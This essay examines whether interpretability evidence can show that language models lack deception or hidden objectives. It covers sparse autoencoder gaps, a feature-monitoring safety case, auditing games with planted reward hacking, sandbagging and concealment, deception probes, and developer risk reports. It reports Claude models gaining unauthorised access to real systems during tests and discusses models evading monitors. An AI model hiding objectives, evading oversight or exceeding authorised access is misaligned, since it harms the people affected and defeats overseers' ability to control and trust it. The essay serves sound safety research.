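Gross and colleagues' method can in principle prove a bound on anything that has a formal specification, such as correct addition or a memory error in software. In 2009, Gerwin Klein and colleagues completed a machine-checked proof that the C code of seL4, a small operating system kernel, meets its specification. The code therefore never writes past the end of a block of memory, if the proof's assumptions about the compiler, the hardware and a few other things hold. This absence claim covers every input, but it concerns ordinary program code rather than a network's weights, and Klein and colleagues could prove it only because "memory error" has an exact meaning.

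Deception has no such definition. To prove that a model never says something it represents as false in order to win approval, a developer would first have to specify which activations represent a statement as false and which track approval. The proof would apply only to those activations. If the developer has chosen the wrong ones, or if the model can also deceive people by using others, the model may still be deceptive even if the proof is valid.

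One response is to define the harm by another AI model's judgment. Wu and Hilton suggest that "writes buggy code" could mean that GPT-4 answers yes when someone shows it the code and asks whether there are any bugs. The Center's plan uses a "catastrophe detector" *C*, which might be a group of AI models that investigate what the model *M* has done. The probability that *C*(*M*(*x*)) = 1 is well defined for any distribution of inputs. But a probability of zero shows only that the detector never raises an alarm. The model may be harmless, or it may fool the detector every time. The Center acknowledges that a model smarter than its detector could do this, and treats it as a separate problem.

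Some harms, such as a command that deletes a server's logs, are easier to specify. But ordinary software can often recognise and block these outputs, as Wu and Hilton note for single forbidden tokens, and this requires no explanation of the network. A proof about the weights would be more valuable for harms that depend on why the model did something, but those are also the hardest to define.

*Returning to ARC* suggests a way to avoid defining deception. If researchers understood mechanistically why a model's answers are accurate in training, they could predict when the answers would stop being accurate, for example because the model tells the truth only when it believes it is in training. Developers would then need to define only accuracy, but they would still need an explanation that covers the reasons for the model's accuracy, including any that stop applying after training. The Center's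 methods can't yet produce such an explanation for a trained language model.

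## What must be complete before absence can be inferred?

Nobody can yet prove that a large language model never does something harmful, but some researchers have hoped they might reach the same conclusion by listing every part of the network, saying what each part does, and finding nothing dangerous. This works only if the list is complete in several respects, and current lists aren't. In 2024 a researcher at Anthropic sketched a less demanding safety case based on monitoring a few suspicious features. It needs a much shorter list, but it also requires showing that the model can't cause harm without using one of those features.

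### From a list of parts to an absence claim

*The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, traces this strategy to two Anthropic publications, *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al., 2022) and *Interpretability Dreams* (Olah, 2023).

Elhage et al. wanted to be confident that a model would never deliberately deceive or manipulate anyone, including in ways nobody had thought to look for. They thought a list of all the model's features would help, and this plan became known as enumerative safety. But because of superposition, researchers couldn't list the features simply by going through the neurons.

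They also realised that finding a deception feature wouldn't be enough to judge a model unsafe, because a model that can follow a crime novel has to represent deception. They suggested subtler claims, such as that no deception feature takes part in certain circuits. To make these claims, researchers have to know how the features connect as well as what they are.

Written out in full, the argument from a list to an absence claim about a range of inputs *X* needs four premises:

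- coverage: every part that could contribute to the harmful behaviour is on the list;
- description: researchers have correctly described what each part does, including when it is only weakly active;
- combination: the listed parts can't produce the behaviour together in a way that the list doesn't reveal;
- range: all of this holds for every input in *X*, including inputs that nobody tried while making the list.

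In the exception example, coverage is easy because anyone can count the neurons, but description is harder. Suppose researchers label each neuron by which of 1,000 random pairs activate it. Unless (41, 87) is among those pairs, they will list the extra unit but wrongly label it "unused".

### Missing features

For a language model, researchers usually get their list of features from a sparse autoencoder, and they call the full set a dictionary. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three sparse autoencoders on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then a commercial model, with dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features.

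Even the largest dictionary, with 34 million features, had gaps. Claude 3 Sonnet could name all the London boroughs when asked, but the researchers could find features for only about 60% of them. Whether a concept had its own feature depended largely on how often it appeared in the training data. About 12 million of the features were in use, and a concept was more likely than not to have its own feature only if it appeared at least about once in 12 million tokens. Templeton and colleagues estimate that covering a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would take a dictionary with roughly a billion features in use, about 80 times as many.

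This is a serious problem for safety because the concepts that matter most may be very rare. Weng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) describe safety as a "low-frequency concept domain" for sparse autoencoders, and say that explaining the features in detail takes too many resources to be practical. A secret trigger phrase might not appear in the autoencoder's training data at all.

The other features in the largest dictionary, about 22 million, were "dead", meaning that none was active in a sample of ten million tokens. Most of them probably failed to train properly. But a working feature that is active on one token in a billion would have only about a 1% chance of appearing in a sample that size, so researchers who discard dead features could also discard one that detects a rare trigger.

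A concept without its own feature may still be represented in the reconstructed activations. Templeton and colleagues point out that features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City. The boroughs' missing features are therefore weaker evidence of lost information, but a more serious problem for enumeration, because someone could read every label in the dictionary without learning that the model knew about a particular borough.

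The three dictionaries explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, so they may have lost up to 35%. Better autoencoders would reduce this error, but variance is a poor measure of whether anything dangerous is missing. Suppose a harmful mechanism is active on one token in a billion, and on that token is as large as all the other activity in the layer. It would account for about a billionth of the total variance. A dictionary that explained 99.9999% of the variance would leave a millionth unexplained, which is a thousand times the mechanism's share, so it could still miss the mechanism entirely.

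### Lists that change

Which features are on the list also depends on how many the researchers ask for. Templeton and colleagues' smallest dictionary had a single feature for San Francisco, which split into two in the middle-sized dictionary and eleven in the largest. The larger dictionaries also had features for concepts that the smallest one had missed. Splitting a feature needn't matter for safety, since several narrow features can together represent the same thing as one broad feature. New concepts do matter, because they show that the smaller dictionary was incomplete without showing that the larger one is complete.

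Changing the training data can have a similar effect. *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (2026) describes adapting a sparse autoencoder with 131,072 features to text about safety. On one collection of prompts, 11,776 of the adapted version's safety features were at positions in the feature list that the original set of safety features hadn't included. Some of these positions may have changed meaning, so this doesn't show that the original list lacked 11,776 concepts. But someone who monitored only the original set would not have been monitoring those positions.

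An incomplete list can still reveal something nobody expected. *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) argues that sparse autoencoders are best at discovering unknown concepts, even if other tools are better for acting on known ones. That seems a fair reading of sparse autoencoders' mixed record. They are useful for finding problems, but finding one unknown concept doesn't show that there are no others.

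### Labels that are only partly right

For a feature's label to be correct, the concept should be present when the feature is active (specificity), and the feature should be active when the concept is present (sensitivity). Templeton and colleagues tested specificity by asking another model, Claude 3 Opus, to compare about 1,000 activations of a feature with its label. For the features they examined closely, strong activations nearly always matched the label, but weaker ones matched less reliably. The Golden Gate Bridge feature, for example, also responded weakly to other San Francisco landmarks.

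Inferring absence depends on a feature's sensitivity, meaning how often it is active when the concept it represents is present. Templeton and colleagues had more trouble measuring this than specificity. If a "plans to deceive the user" feature is active only 70% of the time that the model is planning deception, its inactivity is weak evidence of honesty. Researchers can't easily measure that rate without an independent way to tell when the model is planning deception. Templeton and colleagues acknowledge that their list of features is incomplete and that they lack rigorous ways to test whether the features capture what the model computes.

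### Harm from harmless parts

A list of parts can be complete and correctly labelled without showing what the parts do together. Suppose we remove the extra unit from the exception network and add two others. One is active whenever the first number is 41, the other whenever the second number is 87, and each adds 6 points to the score for the answer 16. Suppose also that the right answer normally leads every other answer by 10 points. When only one of the units is active, the right answer still leads 16 by 4 points, so the network gets the sum right. On 41 + 87 both units are active, so 16 gains 12 points and beats the right answer, 15, by 2.

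The labels "first number is 41" and "second number is 87" are both correct, and deleting either unit would correct the error. But to predict the error from the list, researchers would have to add the units' effects and compare the total with the 10-point lead. They could do this for two units, but twelve million features form about 72 trillion pairs, and a harmful combination might involve many more than two features.

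Most combinations never occur, so a clever search needn't try them all. But Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham proved in 2024 that many versions of the circuit-finding problem, such as finding the smallest circuit that reproduces a behaviour, have no efficient method that is guaranteed to solve them. Their results assume that P and NP are different, as most computer scientists believe. Many of the problems remain hard even if researchers accept an approximate answer. These are worst-case results, and a network produced by ordinary training may be much easier to analyse than the worst case. Still, a developer can't assume that a search was exhaustive just because it used a good algorithm. Cryptographic theory also shows that some deliberately planted behaviours cannot feasibly be detected.

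### Inputs that nobody listed

Sparse autoencoders learn from a sample of text, and their features may work less well on other text. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether these features helped detect harmful intent in users' prompts that differed from the training examples. The features did worse than ordinary probes.

That test covers one use of sparse autoencoders, so it doesn't show that their features are wrong. But spotting harmful requests in an unfamiliar form is close to what a safety team would need them for. A feature list that holds for web pages may not hold for a model that has worked on a company's servers for two days and has a context full of commands and error messages.

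### Are the neurons a better list?

In late 2026, two publications gave researchers some reason to return to individual neurons, the list they had started with. Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that most individual neurons are understandable. Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of the neurons in one open language model have one main job, if a neuron's positive and negative activations are counted separately. Anthropic's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* found that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once.

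Neurons are easier to enumerate because the list of them is fixed. It doesn't grow when researchers change a setting, and it has no dead entries that a better training run might activate. It also has no reconstruction error, since the neurons' activations are the values the network actually uses. The list therefore covers the MLPs without further work, but attention heads need a separate account.

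The premise about description is still far from met. In a model with 500,000 neurons, a 10% remainder is 50,000 neurons. A neuron with one main function may also have minor ones, and a rare harmful behaviour is more likely to be a minor function than a main one. Anthropic's finding doesn't rule out minor functions, because a neuron that contributes one concept at a time could contribute different concepts on different inputs. The premise about combinations is no easier to satisfy than before, and may be harder if a single behaviour depends on thousands of neurons.

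So the neuron findings make the project look more practical, but they don't bring an absence claim much closer. They mainly make the work more manageable, since a person or a model can read half a million fairly clean descriptions and could concentrate on those that don't make sense.

### A safety case built on a few features

*Three Sketches of ASL-4 Safety Case Components* (Grosse, 2024) contains the fullest attempt so far to build a safety case on features. ASL-4 is the level in Anthropic's safety policy for models that could cause a catastrophe through misuse or by acting on their own. Grosse's main concern is that such a model might deliberately sabotage the company or its safety tests. The sketch is hypothetical rather than company policy, and Grosse says it doesn't fully succeed.

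The interpretability argument has roughly these steps:

1. Use a sparse autoencoder or a similar method to extract features from the model.
2. Identify features of high concern, such as intent to carry out a harmful plan. Researchers could use automatically written labels, and could see which features become active when they instruct the model to misbehave or alter its activations to make it do so.
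3. Take several model organisms, which are models that researchers have deliberately trained to have a known flaw, and switch these features off. Check that the harmful behaviour stops.
4. Monitor the features while the model is in use. If they are active more than a handful of times, withdraw the model and go back to a weaker one.
5. Have a red team train new model organisms that try to misbehave without being caught, and see whether the method catches them.

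Features of medium concern are a problem only in some contexts. A model that lies while playing a dishonest salesman in a story, for example, is doing what the user asked, so these features warrant a closer look at the session rather than immediate withdrawal.

The central claim is that the model can't sabotage the organisation or undermine oversight without setting off the monitor. Let *B* be the outputs that amount to sabotage and *H* the set of high-concern features. The claim is then:

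for every *x* in *X*, if *f*(*x*) is in *B*, then some feature in *H* is active on *x*.

This claim requires much less than a full inventory. The monitor can ignore features for London boroughs, and most of the dictionary can be mislabeled. The model can also have a harmful disposition, since the developer hopes to catch it when it first shows. But the claim still covers every route to sabotage, including those that bypass the features in *H*.

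### Does ablation show that a feature is necessary?

In the LessWrong discussion of *Anthropic: Three Sketches of ASL-4 Safety Case Components*, one reader objected to the ablation step, which tests whether switching off a feature stops a model organism from misbehaving. If it does, that is some evidence that the feature contributes to sabotage, but the reader couldn't see why it would be strong evidence, let alone show that sabotage is impossible without the feature. Another combination of features might also produce sabotage, as might a mechanism that doesn't resemble a feature at all. The reader also expected the evidence to get weaker as models become more capable, because they will have more ways to do harm.

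This objection seems logically right. The ablation shows that one network needed the feature on the inputs tested, but the safety case concerns a different network on all of *X*. Even in the same network, other parts can take over when one is missing, as happens in self-repair.

Another reader replied that the evidence could still be valuable. If researchers found, with little searching, a feature that was necessary for misbehaviour in all of a diverse and realistic set of model organisms, this reader would be over 80% confident that it would catch any particular sabotage attempt by a scheming ASL-4 model. Catching 80% of attempts would cut the risk by a factor of five if the developer then shut the model down. The ease of the search matters because anyone who tries thousands of features will probably find one that fits a few model organisms by chance.

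The same reader had two substantial concerns: that such a feature may not exist, and that it would give too many false alarms. A service that handles a million sessions a day and tolerates five false alarms in 100 days would need a false-alarm rate of no more than one in 20 million sessions. To meet that rate, a feature for harmful intent would have to stay inactive in a great many sessions that involve harmless fiction, such as thrillers.

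Another weakness is that the sketch relies on only three model organisms. One critic who noted this thought that even if the monitor worked on all three, there would still be roughly a one-third chance that it would fail completely in use. That estimate is a guess, but a reasonable one. If the three were a random sample of misaligned models, three successes would give a 95% upper bound of 63% on the failure rate. But the sample wouldn't be random, because researchers can only build the kinds of misalignment they have thought of.

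The model might also learn to avoid the monitor. Grosse assumes it couldn't do so without a training signal that rewarded it for keeping the monitored features inactive, so the sketches rule out training against them. A reader suggested testing this assumption by asking a model to write a travel guide to San Francisco while activating the Golden Gate Bridge feature as little as possible. Researchers could see whether larger models are better at this.

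### Where would the features come from?

The other main objection is that features of high concern are hard to find. A model must almost never activate them in ordinary use, or the monitoring rule would force the developer to withdraw it. But a sparse autoencoder learns only features that are active in its training data, so when it is trained on the model's ordinary use, it is least likely to learn the features that the safety case depends on.

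The reader who raised this point also suggested ways round it. Researchers could learn the features from the model as it was before safety training, or from transcripts of harmful behaviour that the model didn't write. They could also change the model's activations to steer it towards misbehaviour. Asking it to misbehave is less promising, because a model that would attempt a catastrophe on request shouldn't be in use anyway.

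All of these methods rely on the assumption that the feature would look the same in a real case, which is most plausible for features of medium concern. A model probably lies quite often in harmless games and stories, so researchers could learn a feature for lying there and test whether it is also active when the model assures a user that code with a hidden flaw is safe. The reader thought they might gather enough evidence to find this transfer likely, but would struggle to become highly confident.

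Someone who had worked on the sketch agreed that finding the features was an open problem and might not be possible. They suggested using combinations of features instead, such as a feature for harmful intent being active while features for fictional characters are not, or applying the same argument to circuits. Either could reduce false alarms. But a stricter condition for raising the alarm also makes real cases easier to miss, such as a model planning sabotage in the form of a story.

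### Is it harder to show that a capability is absent?

Some safety arguments avoid these difficulties by claiming that the model couldn't cause a catastrophe even if it tried. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, call this an argument from total inability, and distinguish it from the argument that a capable model is trustworthy. Grosse thought in 2024 that inability was probably the cleanest argument for the safety of models at the time, but expected to need other arguments as models improved. Bowman (2025), in *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, reports on Anthropic's safety case for Claude Opus 4 and says that such models, if unmonitored, can already "do a lot of quite scary things".

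Ruling out a capability from a list of a model's parts is harder than ruling out a disposition, because the parts of a capability often look harmless. A model could help someone make a nerve agent using its knowledge of chemistry, laboratory equipment and planning, all of which researchers would expect to find in a useful model. A disposition to deceive may have a more distinctive part, such as an activation that tracks whether anyone is likely to check the model's output.

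A model's capabilities also include what modest further training can bring out, but the list describes only the current network. A day of fine-tuning may connect existing parts in new ways and lead the model to use knowledge that didn't previously affect its answers. A claim about the deployed model's disposition doesn't have this problem, because it concerns one set of weights.

Evaluators who rely on tests can check whether a capability is absent by training the model on the dangerous task, or on a harmless substitute, and measuring its performance. Grosse's sketches recommend this wherever possible. If the model still fails after competent people have spent more on training than the expected attackers could, it most likely lacks the capability. This answers the objection that nobody tried hard enough to elicit the capability, but it is less convincing if the evaluators have no good examples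 to train on or if the model can resist the training.

No comparable test exists for dispositions. If a model deceives people after evaluators train it to, this shows that it can acquire the disposition, not that it already had it. Evaluators also can't create every situation in which the disposition might show. Evidence from inside the network is therefore more valuable for dispositions, even though current methods can't complete the list.

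If a network adds all 12,769 pairs correctly, a complete account of its parts could show that it isn't disposed to get any sum wrong. But the claim that nobody can make it get a sum wrong would still be false, because anyone with the weights could add the extra unit in a few minutes. That claim would be false of any network that people can edit or retrain without limit.

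## How reliably have internal methods found hidden objectives?

Nobody can yet list everything inside a large language model, but an incomplete method might still find most hidden objectives. To test this, researchers plant an objective in a model and count how often investigators who don't know what it is can find it. Internal methods have sometimes found what conversation with the model did not reveal, but in a 2026 comparison on 56 models they did worse than well-designed prompting. Even a much better record would support a claim that a model has no hidden objectives only if the planted objectives resembled those that ordinary training might produce.

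### Auditing games

In an auditing game, one group plants a flaw in a model and another group looks for it. Samuel Marks and others ran the best-known game in 2025. They gave a model a hidden objective of reward hacking, which means getting high scores in training by exploiting flaws in the scoring. They also trained the model to conceal this objective. Three of the four auditing teams found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

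In this game, the teams with interpretability tools and access to the training data did much better than a team with neither. Seth and Sankarapu cite this result as evidence that interpretability can uncover hidden objectives, but the comparison can't show whether the tools or the data made the difference. If the training data include documents that describe the objective, a team can find it by searching the data, without looking inside the network. That might not work for an objective that arose unplanned, because it might not be written down anywhere.

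The game also involved only one model with one objective. Even if we treat the four teams as a random sample of possible audits, one failure in four is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true miss rate of up to 75%.

Jordan Taylor and others found in 2025 that, in an auditing game, auditors who could only converse with models couldn't identify the ones that were sandbagging. This result is a reason to want other evidence, though it doesn't show that internal methods would have succeeded.

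Human teams can play each game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Trenton Bricken and others therefore replaced the teams with AI agents, which they could run repeatedly on the model from the Marks game. AuditBench extends this approach to many more models.

### Fifty-six models and an automated auditor

Sheshadri and colleagues trained versions of the open model Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some, such as flattering the user, show up in most conversations. Others appear only in certain contexts. One model subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers but treats everyone else normally.

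They planted each behaviour in two ways, training some models on transcripts of it and others on 40,000 documents describing fictional evaluations in which a model had shown it. They then trained the models not to confess, again in two ways. The milder method gave the model examples of answers that revealed nothing, and the stronger one also penalised confessions. Four combinations for each of 14 behaviours make 56 models.

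The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model it was auditing, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. At the end it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour and succeeded if a separate model judged any of them correct. Sheshadri and colleagues ran the auditor 16 times on each model with each tool.

With chat alone, the auditor succeeded 35.5% of the time. The three most effective tools worked from outside the network, using a second model to write many varied prompts. These prompts got the audited model to continue a piece of raw text (58.0%), write the user's next message (53.2%) or continue an answer that the prompt had already begun (51.6%). They can work because a model that has learned to hide something when it answers as an assistant may still reveal it when it writes in another role.

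The five internal tools included a sparse autoencoder and an activation oracle, which is a model trained to describe another model's activations in words. Two others steered the model by adding a direction to its activations, and the fifth translated activations from a middle layer into predictions of the next token. On average, how much these tools helped depended on how the researchers had trained the audited model:

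| How they planted the behaviour | Training against confessing | Effect of internal tools on success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Milder | Up from 40.2% to 46.9% |
| Transcripts | Milder | Almost none |
| Documents | Stronger | Down 3.5 points |
| Transcripts | Stronger | Down 3.8 points |

An extra tool can lower the success rate by misleading the auditor. Steering the models towards honesty reduced overall success to 22.3%, because they often confessed to misalignment they didn't have, and the auditor wasted time investigating these confessions.

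The internal tools clearly helped in some cases. One model was sceptical about AI regulation, but only when someone brought up specific legislation. The auditor identified this in one of 16 runs with chat alone and in eight with the sparse autoencoder, which showed active features for AI governance and criticism of government. Those features led the auditor to ask questions that exposed the behaviour. The auditor succeeded in 14 runs with the activation oracle, but in 15 with each of two prompting tools. None of the internal tools helped with the model that favoured Anthropic researchers. Having that model write users' messages did help, because the users it invented claimed to work at Anthropic.

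In another case, the auditor had good internal evidence but didn't use it. The model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that only gave the expected answers to the tests. The sparse autoencoder found a closely related feature, for the input and output format of competitive programming problems, but the auditor kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that more capable agents may make better use of such evidence. Their results therefore measure how well a particular auditor used particular tools, and a stronger auditor might do much better with the same activations.

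### Probes for deception

Probes have performed much better, but on an easier task. They test for a property that researchers have already chosen and can label in examples, so nobody has to guess what the hidden objective might be. Seth and Sankarapu report that the deception probes built by Goldowsky-Dill and others in 2025 caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses in realistic scenarios, with a 1% false-positive rate. Given one deceptive and one honest response, the probes scored the deceptive one higher 96% to 99.9% of the time.

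A false-positive rate of 1% is too high for some uses. In a service that produces a million responses a day, it means about 10,000 false alarms. If ten of the day's responses were deceptive, the probe would probably catch nine or ten of them, but only about one alarm in a thousand would be genuine. A developer could use the probe to choose which conversations to examine more closely. For the most worrying features, though, Grosse's sketch of a safety case would require withdrawing the model after every alarm, and a developer couldn't do that with so many false alarms.

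The detection rate also applies to individual responses rather than to models. A model with a hidden objective might answer honestly throughout an evaluation because nothing in the evaluation gave it a reason to lie, and even a perfect deception probe would then find nothing.

Probes can still reveal things that a model's final answers don't. Seth and Sankarapu cite an experiment on reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer. A probe showed that the models' internal inclination to refuse a request dropped sharply partway through the reasoning.

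Google DeepMind found that sparse autoencoders do worse than probes at spotting harmful requests. Seth and Sankarapu cite other groups with similar results, including one that tested automatically labelled features for detecting deception. They also cite a comparison in which sparse autoencoders did worse even than random baselines. But the case of the model biased against AI regulation suggests that sparse autoencoders can still help an auditor who doesn't yet know what to look for.

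### How much reassurance comes from finding nothing?

Suppose an evaluator starts with a 10% probability that a model has a hidden objective. Let *m* be the method's miss rate, the share of models with a hidden objective in which it finds nothing, and *f* the share of clean models in which it raises a false alarm. If it finds nothing, Bayes' rule gives a new probability of

0.1*m* / (0.1*m* + 0.9(1 − *f*)).

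If a model has a 10% chance of having a hidden objective, and a method never raises false alarms but misses a quarter of cases, a clean result lowers that chance to about 2.7%, or one in 37. That is useful evidence, but it doesn't rule the objective out. The best tool in AuditBench missed 42% of the time, so under the same assumptions a clean result would lower the chance to 4.5%. On the hardest models in AuditBench, the average miss rate across tools was 78%, and a clean result would lower the chance only to 8%.

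These figures are optimistic because they assume no false alarms. If a method that misses a quarter of cases also flags half of all clean models, a clean result lowers the 10% to 5.3% rather than 2.7%. Nobody can work out the false-alarm rate *f* from AuditBench, because all 56 models have a hidden behaviour and the auditor must always make ten guesses, with no option to report that a model is clean.

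To get from 10% to 0.1%, the evaluator needs a miss rate of about 0.9%. By the 3/*n* rule, showing this with 95% confidence takes about 330 model organisms without a miss. AuditBench has 56 models, but they aren't independent because four share each of its 14 behaviours. A perfect score would bound the miss rate at about 19% if we count only the behaviours, compared with about 5% if all 56 models were independent.

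Repeating the audit may not help much, because every run can fail for the same reason. An auditor that never mentions Anthropic, for example, will overlook the favouritism towards the company's researchers in every run. If each audit of one of the hardest models had an independent 78% chance of failing, ten in a row would all fail only about 8% of the time, but a shared cause of failure makes that figure too low. Combining different methods should help more, if researchers can show that the methods fail for different reasons.

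### Are planted flaws like natural ones?

The calculation also requires the hidden objectives of the 330 model organisms to be representative of those a real model might have, and nobody knows whether this is true of any set of model organisms.

Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge a reason why planted flaws may be easier to find. They added each behaviour through a short period of extra training, and Julian Minder and others have shown that such narrow training changes a small, readable part of a network's representations. Minder's team built an agent that compared activations from before and after the extra training, and it identified the subject of that training significantly more accurately than agents that relied on prompting. A behaviour that developed gradually over months of training on many tasks might be spread more thinly across the representations, and investigators might not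 have a version of the network from just before it appeared for comparison.

In AuditBench, the tools' success depended heavily on how the hidden objective was planted. The average success rate across all the tools was 51.3% on models trained on documents with the milder training against confessing, but 22.2% on those trained on transcripts with the stronger version. On the second group, nine of the 12 extra tools did worse than chat alone, and none improved on it by more than 2.1 percentage points. Testing only on the first group would have greatly overstated how well the tools work on the second. Sheshadri and colleagues don't know which group better resembles a future frontier model, and recommend testing on as many kinds of model as possible.

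Even a small doubt on this point can outweigh an excellent test record. Suppose a method misses only 0.9% of planted objectives, but there is a one-in-five chance that a natural objective is of a kind it can't detect. It would then miss about 21% of natural objectives, so a clean result would lower the probability of a hidden objective from 10% to about 2.3%, instead of to 0.1%. Testing another thousand planted objectives of the same kind would hardly change the 2.3%.

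Auditors who reliably find planted errors could still miss errors that arise in other ways. Suppose researchers plant a wrong answer in each of 330 adding networks by inserting an extra unit, and auditors find every one by looking for units that are nearly always off. They would also find the error in the exception example, the network that adds correctly except on one pair, because an extra unit causes it. But in another network, the wrong answer might come from a few hundred ordinary neurons whose combined output happens to be wrong for a particular pair. That network would have no unusual unit to find, so the auditors' 330 successes would not show that they could find this error.

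Some flaws in real models look rather different from planted ones. In July 2026, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests, after a misconfiguration left a test environment connected to the internet. The UK AI Security Institute reported another incident from its own testing in August. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic blames poor operational security and two problems with the models themselves: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

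Neither problem is much like a hidden objective such as secret loyalty to a foreign government. A model that breaks into a real website because its task was to break into websites is pursuing the goal it was given while ignoring limits it should have respected. An auditor looking for a hidden objective could correctly report that there was none. Anthropic had already described both tendencies in system cards, the documents it publishes about each model, so knowing about them wasn't enough to prevent the incidents.

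But the known natural flaws are only the ones somebody noticed. They don't include any objectives that models hide successfully, and those might resemble the planted objectives more closely than the known flaws do.

### What developers have concluded

Anthropic published its first full assessment of these risks in October 2025, and knew of no comparable assessment from another leading developer. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that there was a "very low, but not completely negligible" risk that Claude Opus 4 would act on its own in ways that contributed significantly to a later catastrophe. They were moderately confident that the model had no consistent, dangerous goals, and that it couldn't reliably carry out complex sabotage without getting caught. They didn't think these two points were enough, so they also examined individual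 routes to sabotage. They called the document a "risk report" rather than a "safety case" because they were estimating the risk, not arguing that it was below a level fixed in advance.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had access to evidence that Anthropic didn't publish. Its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) endorsed the estimate but raised doubts about parts of the argument and evidence. Bowman and colleagues concluded from the exercise, among other lessons, that Anthropic should change how it trains its models so that their written reasoning would be more faithful and easier to monitor.

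Interpretability has had a supporting role in the later reports. In its February 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic lists "exploratory" interpretability investigations and exercises with model organisms among the reasons to think the model couldn't undermine its own alignment assessment. Other reasons include the model's limited reliability on complex tasks and tests of whether it can hide messages in ordinary text. Anthropic used the internal evidence to support its behavioural evidence and didn't offer a complete account of the model's goals. METR (2026) also reviewed this report and disagreed mainly about how sensitive the alignment assessment was, since a model that recognises a test may behave better during it.

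The same report cites the difficulty of producing subtly or coherently misaligned research models as a reason to expect that Opus 4.6 isn't misaligned. This is reasonable, since if researchers struggle to create such a model on purpose, ordinary training may be unlikely to create one by accident. But the difficulty also leaves researchers with few subtly misaligned models on which to test their detection methods.

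By April 2026, much of the argument concerned what models could do undetected. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), on Claude Mythos Preview, assesses how well the model can reason without writing its reasoning down, keep secrets, and act carefully and decisively. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, begins its argument by claiming that its models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to deliberately undermine oversight without leaving evidence. If that is true, the absence of visible misalignment is good evidence that the models have little severe misalignment.

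That report, however, defines misalignment by what happens inside the network. The definition, as quoted in the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), calls misalignment "a latent property of a specific computation". A computation is misaligned if it could influence the output and a reasonable person who fully understood it would object to it. Anthropic adds that this understanding might require interpretability tools that don't exist yet. A model that schemes while producing a single token counts as misaligned, even if the token looks harmless. Anthropic therefore has to infer that such computations are absent without being able to inspect every computation.

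In the report, Anthropic considers it very unlikely that its models have severe, unknown misalignment that affects a broad range of inputs, since this should show up in training or evaluation. Tests could easily miss misalignment that depends on a narrow context, and for this kind Anthropic claims only that the expected harm is low. It says it could be wrong if the models have stronger covert capabilities or recognise evaluations more often than it believes, or if context-dependent misalignment is harder to find and more harmful than it believes.

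Mowshowitz thinks the first claim is probably true for now, but notes that the evidence for it comes from evaluations, which a model with strong covert capabilities might recognise. He also notes that Anthropic concedes many of its other claims would fail if this one did. He doubts that Anthropic would notice severe misalignment, because it missed 141,006 cases in which a model had unintended internet access during an evaluation, including the three break-ins. Anthropic found them only when events at OpenAI prompted a later review.

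Cotra (2026) argues more broadly, in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control, and that it is hard to tell whether models score well on alignment benchmarks only because training taught them to do well on those benchmarks. An evaluator who can't rule this out doesn't know how often the assessment would miss a hidden objective, and so can't say how far a good score should lower the probability that one is present.

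METR reviewed the August report in October 2026 and described its review as relatively lightweight (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to redact or veto the review, although it made no redactions. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was indeed low, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and less to safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

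Jurkovic and colleagues had also seen examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, which led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. They weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. That matters more as models improve, because developers will be less able to rely on a model's limited capabilities and will need more evidence about what it is disposed to do.

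## Can a partial explanation suffice when combined with other evidence?

Developers already combine internal evidence with behavioural tests, monitoring and arguments about a model's capabilities, because none is convincing alone. Some researchers see this as a stopgap until they can explain almost everything in a network. Others think it is the best anyone will achieve, and that a partial explanation is good enough if it helps with a real task. They disagree mainly about how reliable the assurance has to be, whether different methods miss the same problems, and whether a partial explanation still holds when conditions change. Doctors have argued about similar questions for decades, and in one medical trial a plausible mechanism proved badly misleading.

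### The ambitious case

Amodei (2025), in *The Urgency of Interpretability*, compares asking a model about its own deceit to asking people whether they are terrorists. You might learn something from how they answer, but you wouldn't rely on it. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants a tool like an MRI scan for models that would have a high probability of finding tendencies to lie or seek power. He said he would bet strongly on having one within five to ten years, and set Anthropic the goal of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027.

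A scan that finds most problems is a less ambitious goal than it may sound, because it would still miss some, and Amodei says that interpretability is "not an all-or-nothing matter". The argument for near-complete understanding extends his reasoning. If a model can hide a harmful process from tests, the process could also be in whatever part of the network researchers haven't explained.

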